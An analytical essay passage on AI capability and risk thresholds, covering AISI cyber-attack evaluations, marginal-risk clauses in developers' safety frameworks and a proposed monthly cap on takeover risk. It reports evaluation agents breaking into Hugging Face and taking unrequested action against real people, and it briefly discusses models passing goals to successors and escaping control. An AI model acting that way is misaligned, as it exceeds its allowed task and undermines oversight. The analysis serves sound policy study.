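Other considerations suggest that the result understates the danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and noted that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the model's results.

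AISI's findings support OpenAI's decision to classify both Astra models as Critical, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, was more cautious. It concluded that attackers with the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but no attack in its tests succeeded against a "fully hardened" target. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, though no staff were defending it. A policy that uses "hardened" in a threshold has to specify which protections it means, or competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

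### How sharp is the jump?

The argument for a sharp threshold is that an attacker may gain very little from an attack that fails near the end. If so, a model that averages 16 of 32 steps and never finishes is almost harmless, while one that sometimes finishes is not. Releasing the first model that can finish would then be a different kind of act from the release before it, even if the developer followed the same procedure both times.

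But a small, steady improvement in skill can also produce this pattern. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing all 32 steps is *p*³².

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 98 per cent | 52 per cent |
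| 99 per cent | 72 per cent |

A model can double its success rate from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 by raising its success rate at each step from about 96.3 to 98.4 per cent. Irregular's figures fit this pattern of small gains in individual skills producing a large gain on the whole task. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent on tests of individual network attack skills and from 85 to 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, while skill at avoiding detection barely changed. Yet Astra solved a complete scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

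The same arithmetic shows why a finding that a model "never" succeeds can mislead. A model that completes each step 90 per cent of the time has about a 70 per cent chance of failing all ten test runs, and an evaluator might report that it cannot do the task. If criminals then made a thousand attempts against networks like the simulated one, about 34 would succeed. Releasing that model would still cause harm, though less than releasing one that completes each step 95 per cent of the time, which would succeed about 194 times.

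The assumption that every step is equally hard fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well. An average of 16 steps implies a little over a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, and so about a one-in-five chance of finishing. Ten attempts would then all fail only about 9 per cent of the time. It is more likely that some steps are much harder than others and that Mythos Preview got past an obstacle that usually stopped Opus 4.6, which is some evidence for a real jump. The change on Zero Energy, from no successes to success on every attempt, is stronger evidence. However, developers train many versions of a model and AISI saw only a few, and the two versions of Mythos Preview it tested had quite different success rates.

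AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months, or about sixfold a year. Steady doubling has no special point where it becomes dangerous, but any fixed test will look impossible until models reach that level and easy soon afterwards. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its longest tasks were also too easy to show where those models would begin to fail.

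A model's ability also depends on how much its users spend on running it. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) on its simulated networks, and found that recent models would probably have done better with more. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also notes that the boundary of advanced AI shifts with the tools and permissions people give it. A model can therefore be below a threshold at release and cross it a year later, once users have found better ways to run it.

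### When attacks start to pay

Attackers' decisions could create a threshold even if models' abilities rise smoothly. Suppose an attempt costs $100 and a successful one earns $1,000. Attacking is then profitable only if more than one attempt in ten succeeds. A model that completes each of an attack's 32 steps 93 per cent of the time earns $98 per attempt on average, so a criminal seeking profit would not use it. At 94 per cent it earns $138, and he would attack every target he could find. Real targets vary in value, so the total number of attacks would rise less abruptly. Falling costs have a similar effect. In AISI's test, the median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a drop that would make many more targets worth attacking.

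The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At a constant growth rate, reports would have had to almost double every month to produce that result. That is much faster than the growth AISI measured in the length of hacking tasks, so some threshold in cost or ability may have played a part. But victims may also have become more likely to recognise AI and report it, and the count does not show which models the attackers used.

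In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without much changing what attackers want. Overall, the evidence suggests that risk rises steeply with capability rather than jumping at a threshold. Developers still have reason for concern, because the increase in risk from one release to the next can be as large as a jump would be.

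### Time to repair

The time of people who fix widely used software is a shared resource, and the Linux security team has already had to bring in more people to keep up with reports of security flaws.

Delays grow much faster than the number of reports as a team approaches its limit. Suppose a team can repair ten flaws a week on average, reports arrive at random, and repair times vary at random. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, the average time from report to repair is 1/(10 − *f*) weeks, where *f* is the number of flaws reported per week.

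| Flaws reported per week | Average time to repair |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 days |
| 8 | 3.5 days |
| 9 | 7 days |
| 9.5 | 14 days |
| 10 or more | the backlog keeps growing |

Raising the number of reports from five to eight a week adds about two days to the wait for a repair, but raising it from eight to nine and a half adds more than ten. The longer wait is depletion of a shared resource until an attacker exploits a flaw that is still waiting for repair. It then becomes direct harm to the system's owner.

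After the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days". To average 12 hours from report to repair, the team would need to be able to repair 14 more flaws a week than it receives. With nine reports a week, it would need capacity for 23 repairs and would be idle more than half the time. Like the reserve margin on a power grid, this spare capacity is easy to mistake for waste. The summary of an NCSC statement from November, *Cyber chief* (2026), blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now find.

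AI might also lead to more repairs. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, found that people were using AI to detect attacks but not yet widely to sort and repair flaws. They expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, though coordinated effort could eventually reverse this. The British government has since been testing advanced models in its own defences. Its report, *When AI leaves the lab*, cautions that scores on artificial tests reveal little about practical use.

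Repaired flaws stay repaired, so a burst of discoveries could leave old software safer in the end. The danger is greatest while attackers and defenders are both working through the same backlog, so Guo and colleagues recommend giving defenders access first. Suppose defenders start with a backlog of 200 serious flaws and each week repair ten more than they discover, which clears the backlog in 20 weeks. If attackers get an equally capable model after four weeks, 160 flaws are still open, whereas a six-month delay gives defenders time to finish.

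Mythos Preview was supposed to give defenders a head start, but Axios reported in early May that the head start was disappearing faster than expected, because GPT-5.5 was nearly as good within a month. Safeguards on both models might still have kept attackers out. Safeguards would not provide that protection on an open-weight model, since users can remove them. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and that the gap had since narrowed. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks abilities like Astra's may appear in open-weight models in 2027.

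A criminal who hacks a hospital is responsible for the damage, but the attack may also have required an AI model that could find the security flaw and a hospital that had not fixed it. This resembles accumulative harm as Feinberg defines it, though only the criminal intends the result. Of the three, the developer can often take precautions most cheaply, because one restriction on access to its model protects thousands of hospitals. Whether the developer can excuse itself by pointing to a rival's model depends on the baseline used to judge harm.

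### Harm before release

A test of an AI model can itself do damage, unlike a bank stress test. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, a nonprofit that investigated, reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Safeguards applied only at release would have come too late, because the harm happened during testing.

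AISI had a similar problem with its own tests. In August it reported that, in a small number of runs with internet access, agents had taken sustained action against real people that their task didn't call for. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By October it could resume most of its testing. The Zero Energy tests ran without an internet connection.

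These incidents complicate the usual advice to test a model before deciding whether to release it. Evaluators need to know more about the limits of a more dangerous model, but finding those limits is also riskier. For example, turning off the safeguards gives a better measure of what a thief could do with a stolen model, but it also removes a protection if the test environment fails to contain the model.

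### Who should draw the line?

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Each answered on a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The averages for some of the main statements were:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model crosses a threshold | 1.56 |
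| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Panels of different groups should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts also supported capability thresholds, red lines and thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, which a later section covers. They were lukewarm about thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, rating them only 0.28 on average. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that need extra scrutiny. Compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of it.

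Experts agreed less about what should happen when a model crosses a capability threshold. Most thought the developer should add safeguards (1.23), and somewhat fewer thought it should pause development and release if it could not add adequate ones (0.83). The experts also agreed that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which abilities (1.13). That is a serious gap if a capability threshold consists of an ability paired with adequate safeguards.

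Respondents who worked for private companies were less inclined than the rest to say that a developer should notify an independent public body after crossing a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33), and less worried that weak tests make such thresholds hard to set (0.67 against 1.46). Companies may know more about their own tests, but they also benefit when fewer people check them. The survey is limited because almost half of the respondents who gave a country were from the United States or Britain, and its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

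The experts' preference for panels and outside checks seems sensible, because a developer can gain a lot from placing a threshold slightly above its next model. But outside checks only establish whether a model has reached the threshold. AISI had early access to leading models, security experts and no product to sell, and it still expected Zero Energy to last the year.

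## Judging an AI release by the risk it adds

Suppose criminals can already download a model that breaks into company networks. If another company then releases an equally capable model, the release seems to harm nobody, because anyone who wanted such a tool could already get one. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, while its absolute risk is the total. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model that only copies abilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk.

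Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason for measuring risk this way in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability, but evaluators can compare two models on the same tests. The method also suits harms that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends it for these harms, but with the increase expressed as an amount instead of a percentage, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

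The result depends heavily on the baseline. A developer can compare its new model with unaided humans, an earlier year's models, its own last model or a competitor's. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Their baseline is attackers who use little or no AI. Here is an example with invented figures and damage of $1 million per success.

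| Tools available | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 5 | 2 per cent | $10 million |
| A rival's model | 120 | 10 | 3.96 per cent | $47.5 million |
| The rival's model and the new one | 120 | 10 | 4 per cent | $48 million |

The new model adds $0.5 million a year to the harm from this kind of crime compared with the rival's model, and a government would save that amount by blocking the release. AI has made the crime worse by a larger amount, since the two models together add $38 million a year compared with no AI.

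### What the companies' policies allow

Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI, and at least six of these took competitors' models into account, openly or by implication.

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove it. The clause dates from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach. Fortune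 (2025) reported that critics had singled out the idea when the company announced it.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker security for a model whose abilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". The company argues that some precautions do society little good unless the whole industry takes them. The previous version, from February 2025, went further by allowing the company's adoption of its own protocols to depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

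Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so its rating depends partly on competitors' models. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this test. Read literally, it implies that if Meta and a rival each have a model that could enable the same attack, neither model is critical, because the attack could occur with the other. The same reasoning would imply that neither bullet was dangerous in Parfit's case of the two assassins.

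### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because the extra risk from its models would be "small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The first version of the policy, in 2023, had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency".

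Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced the commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the recommendations on its own. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the forefront. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

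The firmest remaining promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, are in an appendix on competitors. They cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions.

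If Anthropic and two rivals are equally advanced and one rival is careless, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it is not in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover.

Anthropic has put some checks on this reasoning. If industry-wide risk is high and the company justifies going ahead partly because it would add little to that risk, it must publish what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total.

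GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reports a second justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Any policy in which the developer judges its own model has this defect.

In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee takes significant responsibility for the change and points out that the policy always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. A commenter called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy massive. That seems right for the most important case, when the evidence is unclear. Previously Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a rival that was passing a threshold without them. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence that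 it is ahead or that its rivals are careful, and it admits that it will often lack that evidence. The February change therefore moved the burden of proof in the opposite direction from Bishop's rule for fisheries, which places it on whoever wants the larger catch.

### When a second model does add risk

To excuse its own release by pointing to a rival's model, a developer has to know what that model can do and how well its owner protects it. This is hard to judge even for the developer's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Companies also keep some safeguards secret and may publicly exaggerate what their models can do. Williams and colleagues add that commercial pressure may lead a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate other companies'.

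Even if the company gets all this right, the second model adds some risk of misuse unless would-be attackers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. If only 40 of 100 attackers have heard of the first model, and a famous company then drops the safeguards on an equally capable one, the other 60 gain a tool. Attackers may also be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

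The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice seriously hurts one user in 100,000 each year. A company with 10 million users would hurt about 100 people a year, and a second company whose chatbot had the same flaw would hurt another 100 if it had 10 million other users. The total harm stays the same only if the second company takes its users from the first. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 per cent, almost double the risk from one model.

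Two models that look equally dangerous at release may pose different risks a year later if users can strip the safeguards from one more easily than from the other.

### Fifty small steps

Even an accurate rule can allow a large increase in danger over time. Suppose the rule allows each new model to be up to 1 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous model already released. If the first model has a danger level of 1, the level after *n* more releases can reach 1.01^*n*.

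| Releases | Increase since the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent |
| 10 | 10 per cent |
| 25 | 28 per cent |
| 50 | 64 per cent |
| 100 | 170 per cent |

If each release raises the level of danger by 1 per cent, fifty releases raise it by about 64 per cent. If five companies make ten of those releases each, every company can truthfully say that it never went much beyond what was already available. Judging each release by the risk it adds also doesn't limit how fast the danger grows. At 1 per cent per release, a company that releases a model every month can raise the level by 13 per cent in a year, and one that releases every week can raise it by 68 per cent. A company can therefore split an increase that would be too large for one release across several smaller ones.

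Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same danger, that each model may look safe compared with the last while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also raise it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. The table shows why, since a fixed percentage increase adds a larger amount of risk as the level rises.

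The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and real releases need not add as much risk as a rule allows. Some may be safer than the last, and better defences can make the same model less dangerous. But the companies' clauses give no figure. OpenAI must avoid a "meaningful" increase in risk, and Anthropic's old exception covered a "small" one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. They argue that without a stated limit, outsiders can't easily see when a company's standards weaken.

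European transport regulation avoids the drift with a principle called GAMAB, after its French initials, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. If each step adds no risk, the risk does not build up over fifty steps. If a rule instead compares each model with the least protected one on the market, a single careless company can lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline but does not prevent it, since OpenAI could keep weakening its protections as long as they remained slightly stronger than the rival's. In the laboratory race described earlier, players were much more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so.

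A developer can even excuse a release by pointing to models it expects from competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count these expected models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose two companies are each holding back a dangerous model, and each expects the other to release within six months. Each calculates that its own release would add only six months of extra risk, so both go ahead. If neither had expected the other to release, both might have waited.

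### Keeping the baseline fixed

One remedy is to keep using the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, with a "pre-AI" one, such as the technology of 2023. It reports that developers are inconsistent about which they use, and recommends that they state their choice clearly and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic already does some of this. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, for instance if the team had only the best AI models of 2023.

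If the limit is 10 per cent above the 2023 level of risk and each release raises risk by 1 per cent, nine releases bring the increase to 9.4 per cent and the tenth breaks the limit by bringing it to 10.5 per cent. The tenth developer can fairly complain that it added no more than the others. The household that tipped the 101st unit into the pond could make the same complaint. Stopping the tenth release also leaves the first nine models in use, and nobody can recall those with open weights.

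A fixed baseline also gets harder to estimate over time. By 2030 few attackers or defenders will be working without AI, so researchers will have to imagine how much crime there would have been without it. Measured against a fixed baseline, an exact copy of a freely available model counts as a great danger, although blocking the copy would achieve almost nothing.

These problems are reasons to keep both comparisons. The comparison with rivals helps a developer decide whether to release one model. The fixed comparison can show a government that the existing models are together too dangerous, even when no single release made them so. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts the comparison with rivals as useful for a particular model, but rejects it as the condition for releasing a series of open-weight models. A government that relied only on the fixed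 comparison would still have to decide who must give something up once the total passed the limit.

### Two laboratories and three developers

Some critics reject marginal risk as a standard. They compare AI developers to laboratories that do gain-of-function research, which makes germs more dangerous to study them. Suppose a laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its director learns that another laboratory is equally careless, that does not make her work acceptable.

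But the example is a weaker objection to judging by marginal risk than it looks. If one laboratory has an 11.4 per cent chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and the chances are independent, two have a 21.4 per cent chance between them. The second laboratory therefore adds 10 percentage points, almost as much as it would alone, and a director who says her marginal risk is small has miscalculated. Williams and colleagues mention a better version of her argument, sometimes used in biosecurity, that one more laboratory handling a virus others already handle adds less risk than one working on a new germ. Those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI developers.

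The critics also argue that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the risk should be a third to a tenth of the total, which is too much if the total includes human extinction. One reply is a case in which the last developer adds far less. Three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, but only a 10 per cent chance of making it safe enough not to. Each is equally likely to be first, and whoever builds one first determines the outcome.

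With three developers, the chance that at least one builds the AI is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. The first such AI has a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe, so the chance of doom is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.28 per cent.

| Developers | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of doom | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 per cent | 72 per cent | 72 points |
| 2 | 96 per cent | 86.4 per cent | 14.4 points |
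| 3 | 99.2 per cent | 89.28 per cent | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 points, about a thirtieth of the total, but any of the three could be counted as the third. If all three are already at work, each can truthfully say that its withdrawal would reduce the chance of doom by only 2.88 points. Those three reductions add up to 8.64 points, while the danger the developers create together is 89.28, so counting only what each one's withdrawal would change leaves most of the danger unassigned. Harm is overdetermined when it would still happen if any one contributor dropped out, as with the death of the pond when ten households each tipped in 15 units.

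In cases like this, marginal risk is the wrong measure of responsibility, though it is still the right figure for a developer that cannot influence the others. Even then, an increase of 2.88 percentage points is not small. With 8.3 billion people alive, it amounts to 239 million expected deaths, which shows why the increase should be stated as an amount and not as a share of the existing risk. Overdetermination also matters less when each developer's risk is low. If each of three developers had a 1 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the third would add 0.98 points, almost the full 1 point.

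These figures are for a third developer as careless as the others, but many people who work at AI companies think that their own company improves the odds. In the same example, a third developer with a 50 per cent chance of making its AI safe would lower the chance of doom from 86.4 to about 76 per cent, because it would sometimes win the race in place of a worse developer. A chance of about 19 per cent would be enough to leave the world no worse off. This is a serious argument for a careful company to stay in the race, and it is close to the one Anthropic gives. But it assumes that the newcomer does not make the others hurry and that it has judged its own carefulness correctly, and three rival companies may each believe that they have. It also leaves out the chance that a smaller group of developers could agree to stop.

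Courts have already dealt with overdetermined harm, meaning harm with more than enough causes to produce it. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine could have saved him by protecting its workers, yet courts in some countries would hold every mine liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI developers could face similar claims, especially a developer that recognised a risk, added safeguards and later removed them because a rival had none.

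### "Others do it too"

A developer that copies a rival's weak safeguards may claim that keeping stronger ones would protect nobody or would ruin the company. Marginal risk is relevant to the first claim. The blogger Scott Alexander considered the second in his 2026 essay *What Deontological Bars?*. A deontological bar is a rule against an act that holds even when breaking it would have good results, such as the rule against assassinating elected leaders.

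Alexander first tries asking what would happen if everybody did the same. By that test, Ukraine should abolish its army, because a world without armies would be better, even though disarming alone would be disastrous. He then tries a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. But people eager to break a norm will look for any sign that it has stopped working. The rule would also let him spread misinformation on his blog for a good cause, since plenty of others already do, and he wouldn't do that.

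Alexander's final version allows someone to break a norm only when it has failed in a way that would let an opponent take advantage of anyone who kept it. Ukraine may therefore keep its army, but Alexander may not spread misinformation, because honest bloggers do not automatically lose to dishonest ones. If honesty lost him 10 per cent of his subscribers, he thinks that would not justify lying, but he can't say what percentage would, and he doubts that any number would make a forbidden act permissible.

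The same question arises for an AI company that would lose customers by keeping its safeguards. If losing 10 per cent of its customers would not excuse dropping the safeguards, perhaps losing half would, but no percentage in between stands out as the threshold. The excuse may improve as the loss grows, without becoming good enough at any exact point. A company could still publish a figure beforehand, so that it could not decide after losing a big contract that its loss was large enough. None of the clauses quoted above contains such a figure.

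Alexander applies his test to people who support the least irresponsible AI company in the hope that it will beat worse ones. He thinks the norm against supporting such companies, if there ever was one, has plainly collapsed, so these people aren't violating it. But he notes that the same reasoning would let someone become a concentration camp guard in order to be slightly less brutal than the other guards. The guard's case differs from that of Ukraine's army because the army fights the country that broke the norm, while the guard hurts people who broke no norm. A company that drops its safeguards to keep up with a rival puts the public at risk, so it is more like the guard, unless staying competitive does protect the public.

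*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that whether someone breaks a bar depends on what they believe. A guest breaks a host's rule against destroying things by smashing a glass on purpose, but not by dropping one. Likewise, someone who works for an AI company breaks a bar against causing catastrophe only if they think the company is likely to cause one. A critic who thinks they are wrong about the risk should argue with them about that instead of accusing them of breaking the bar.

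Commenters objected that a rule is meant to coordinate people who disagree, so it must bind even those who think it gives the wrong answer in a particular case. One added that "thou shalt not kill" is useful because it is short, and that each exception makes it less useful. The author replied that people already read the commandment as a ban on murder, which depends on intent, and do not accuse drivers of breaking it, even though driving carries some risk of killing someone.

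The reply works well for blame but less well for a company deciding on a release. A developer gains from believing that a rival's model is just as dangerous and worse protected, because the belief allows it to drop expensive safeguards. If sincere belief were enough, a company would have a better excuse the less it checked. Vance's duty to find out what one's actions contribute to seems a better standard. OpenAI's clause partly meets it, since the company must confirm what its rival has released before it relaxes its safeguards, but OpenAI also decides whether it has confirmed this.

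## A monthly cap on the risk of AI catastrophe

Judging each release by its marginal risk doesn't limit the danger that all the companies create together. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposes limiting that danger directly. It gives the example of a rule that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". The project is most concerned about AI systems irreversibly taking control from people.

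The cap is the last of four options in the post, after a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and a ban on using the newest models to do AI research. The authors think the cap would be the best of the four if a government ran it well, but also the hardest to run. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as a company's own staff. Each would estimate the risk of the company's planned work over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

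A company near its monthly risk limit could slow down or choose a safer design. If the company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, it could withdraw that model and continue its other work. A rule about computing power would slow all the company's work equally and leave the dangerous model running.

The figure of 1 per cent comes from a worked example. The AI Futures Project supposes that, at full speed, companies need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. It puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75 per cent without regulation and about 40 per cent under the cap. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ is 42 per cent, close to the target. But the cap is meant to slow the companies down. If they took 30 months, the same 1 per cent would give a total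 of about 60 per cent, and the average monthly risk per company would have to fall below 0.6 per cent to keep the total at 40.

The 1 per cent figure reflects a guess about how careful American companies can be without losing their lead to China, not a point at which the danger itself changes. The authors would tighten the cap if China regulated too and relax it if China sped up. A 40 per cent chance of takeover is a large improvement on 75 per cent, but it is still a 40 per cent chance of disaster that not building such systems yet would avoid. The authors acknowledge that the cap is "enormously high" in one sense, since American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

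### Adding up the months

A company that runs a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every month for 30 months has a 74 per cent chance (0.99³⁰) of avoiding one, so its cumulative risk is 26 per cent. This holds even if the risks in different months are correlated, provided that each month's 1 per cent is the chance of catastrophe given that none has happened yet, which economists call the hazard.

If five companies' risks are independent, the chance that all five avoid a catastrophe for 30 months is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22 per cent, so the total risk is 78 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If all five train their models by the same method and the method has a hidden flaw, one discovery by the models could cause a disaster at every company at once. The table shows the total risk after 30 months if such common causes account for none, half or all of each company's 1 per cent monthly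 risk.

| Companies | All risks separate | Half from a common cause | All from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 per cent | 26 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 3 | 60 per cent | 45 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 5 | 78 per cent | 59 per cent | 26 per cent |

Even if all five companies obeyed the cap every month, the total risk could be anywhere from 26 to 78 per cent. Assessors would need to know why each company is dangerous, not just how dangerous it is, to say where in that range the total lies. The total could also be higher if one company's progress makes the others hurry or if thieves copy its model.

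A cap on each company does not cap the total, just as Wikimedia's limit on each bot does not limit the number of bots. A sixth company would add its own 1 per cent, and a company could try to double its allowance by splitting in two. To hold the whole industry to 1 per cent a month, five companies with separate risks would need caps of about 0.2 per cent each, and somebody would have to decide whether to lower those caps to make room for a newcomer.

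A monthly cap also does not limit one company's total risk. Suppose a project would take ten months at a risk of 2 per cent a month, for a total of 18 per cent. If the company stretches the same work over 25 months at 1 per cent a month, it obeys the cap, but its total risk rises to 22 per cent.

### Limits on risk and limits on ability

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, start from a risk tolerance, which acts as a risk budget: the total risk that society will accept from AI. They prefer to state it as probability times severity over a period, such as a maximum chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. If the damage can't be quantified, they would describe the event in words and limit its probability. Their example is a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. That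 is 0.87 per cent a month, so the AI Futures Project's example would let each company run a slightly higher monthly risk of a far worse event.

A developer cannot measure its risk directly, so Campos and colleagues translate its risk tolerance into quantities it can measure. Suppose the tolerance is one successful cyberattack a year, and tests suggest that a model would enable 20 a year without safeguards. The safeguards must then stop 95 per cent of attacks. A stronger model that would enable 100 needs safeguards that stop 99 per cent. Given any two of the tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards, the developer can work out the third. Few safeguards exist for the worst dangers, so in practice the developer has to limit the model's ability.

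Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation authorities do. When they wrote, no AI developer had stated a tolerance. They argue that each developer's choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders cannot see what it is.

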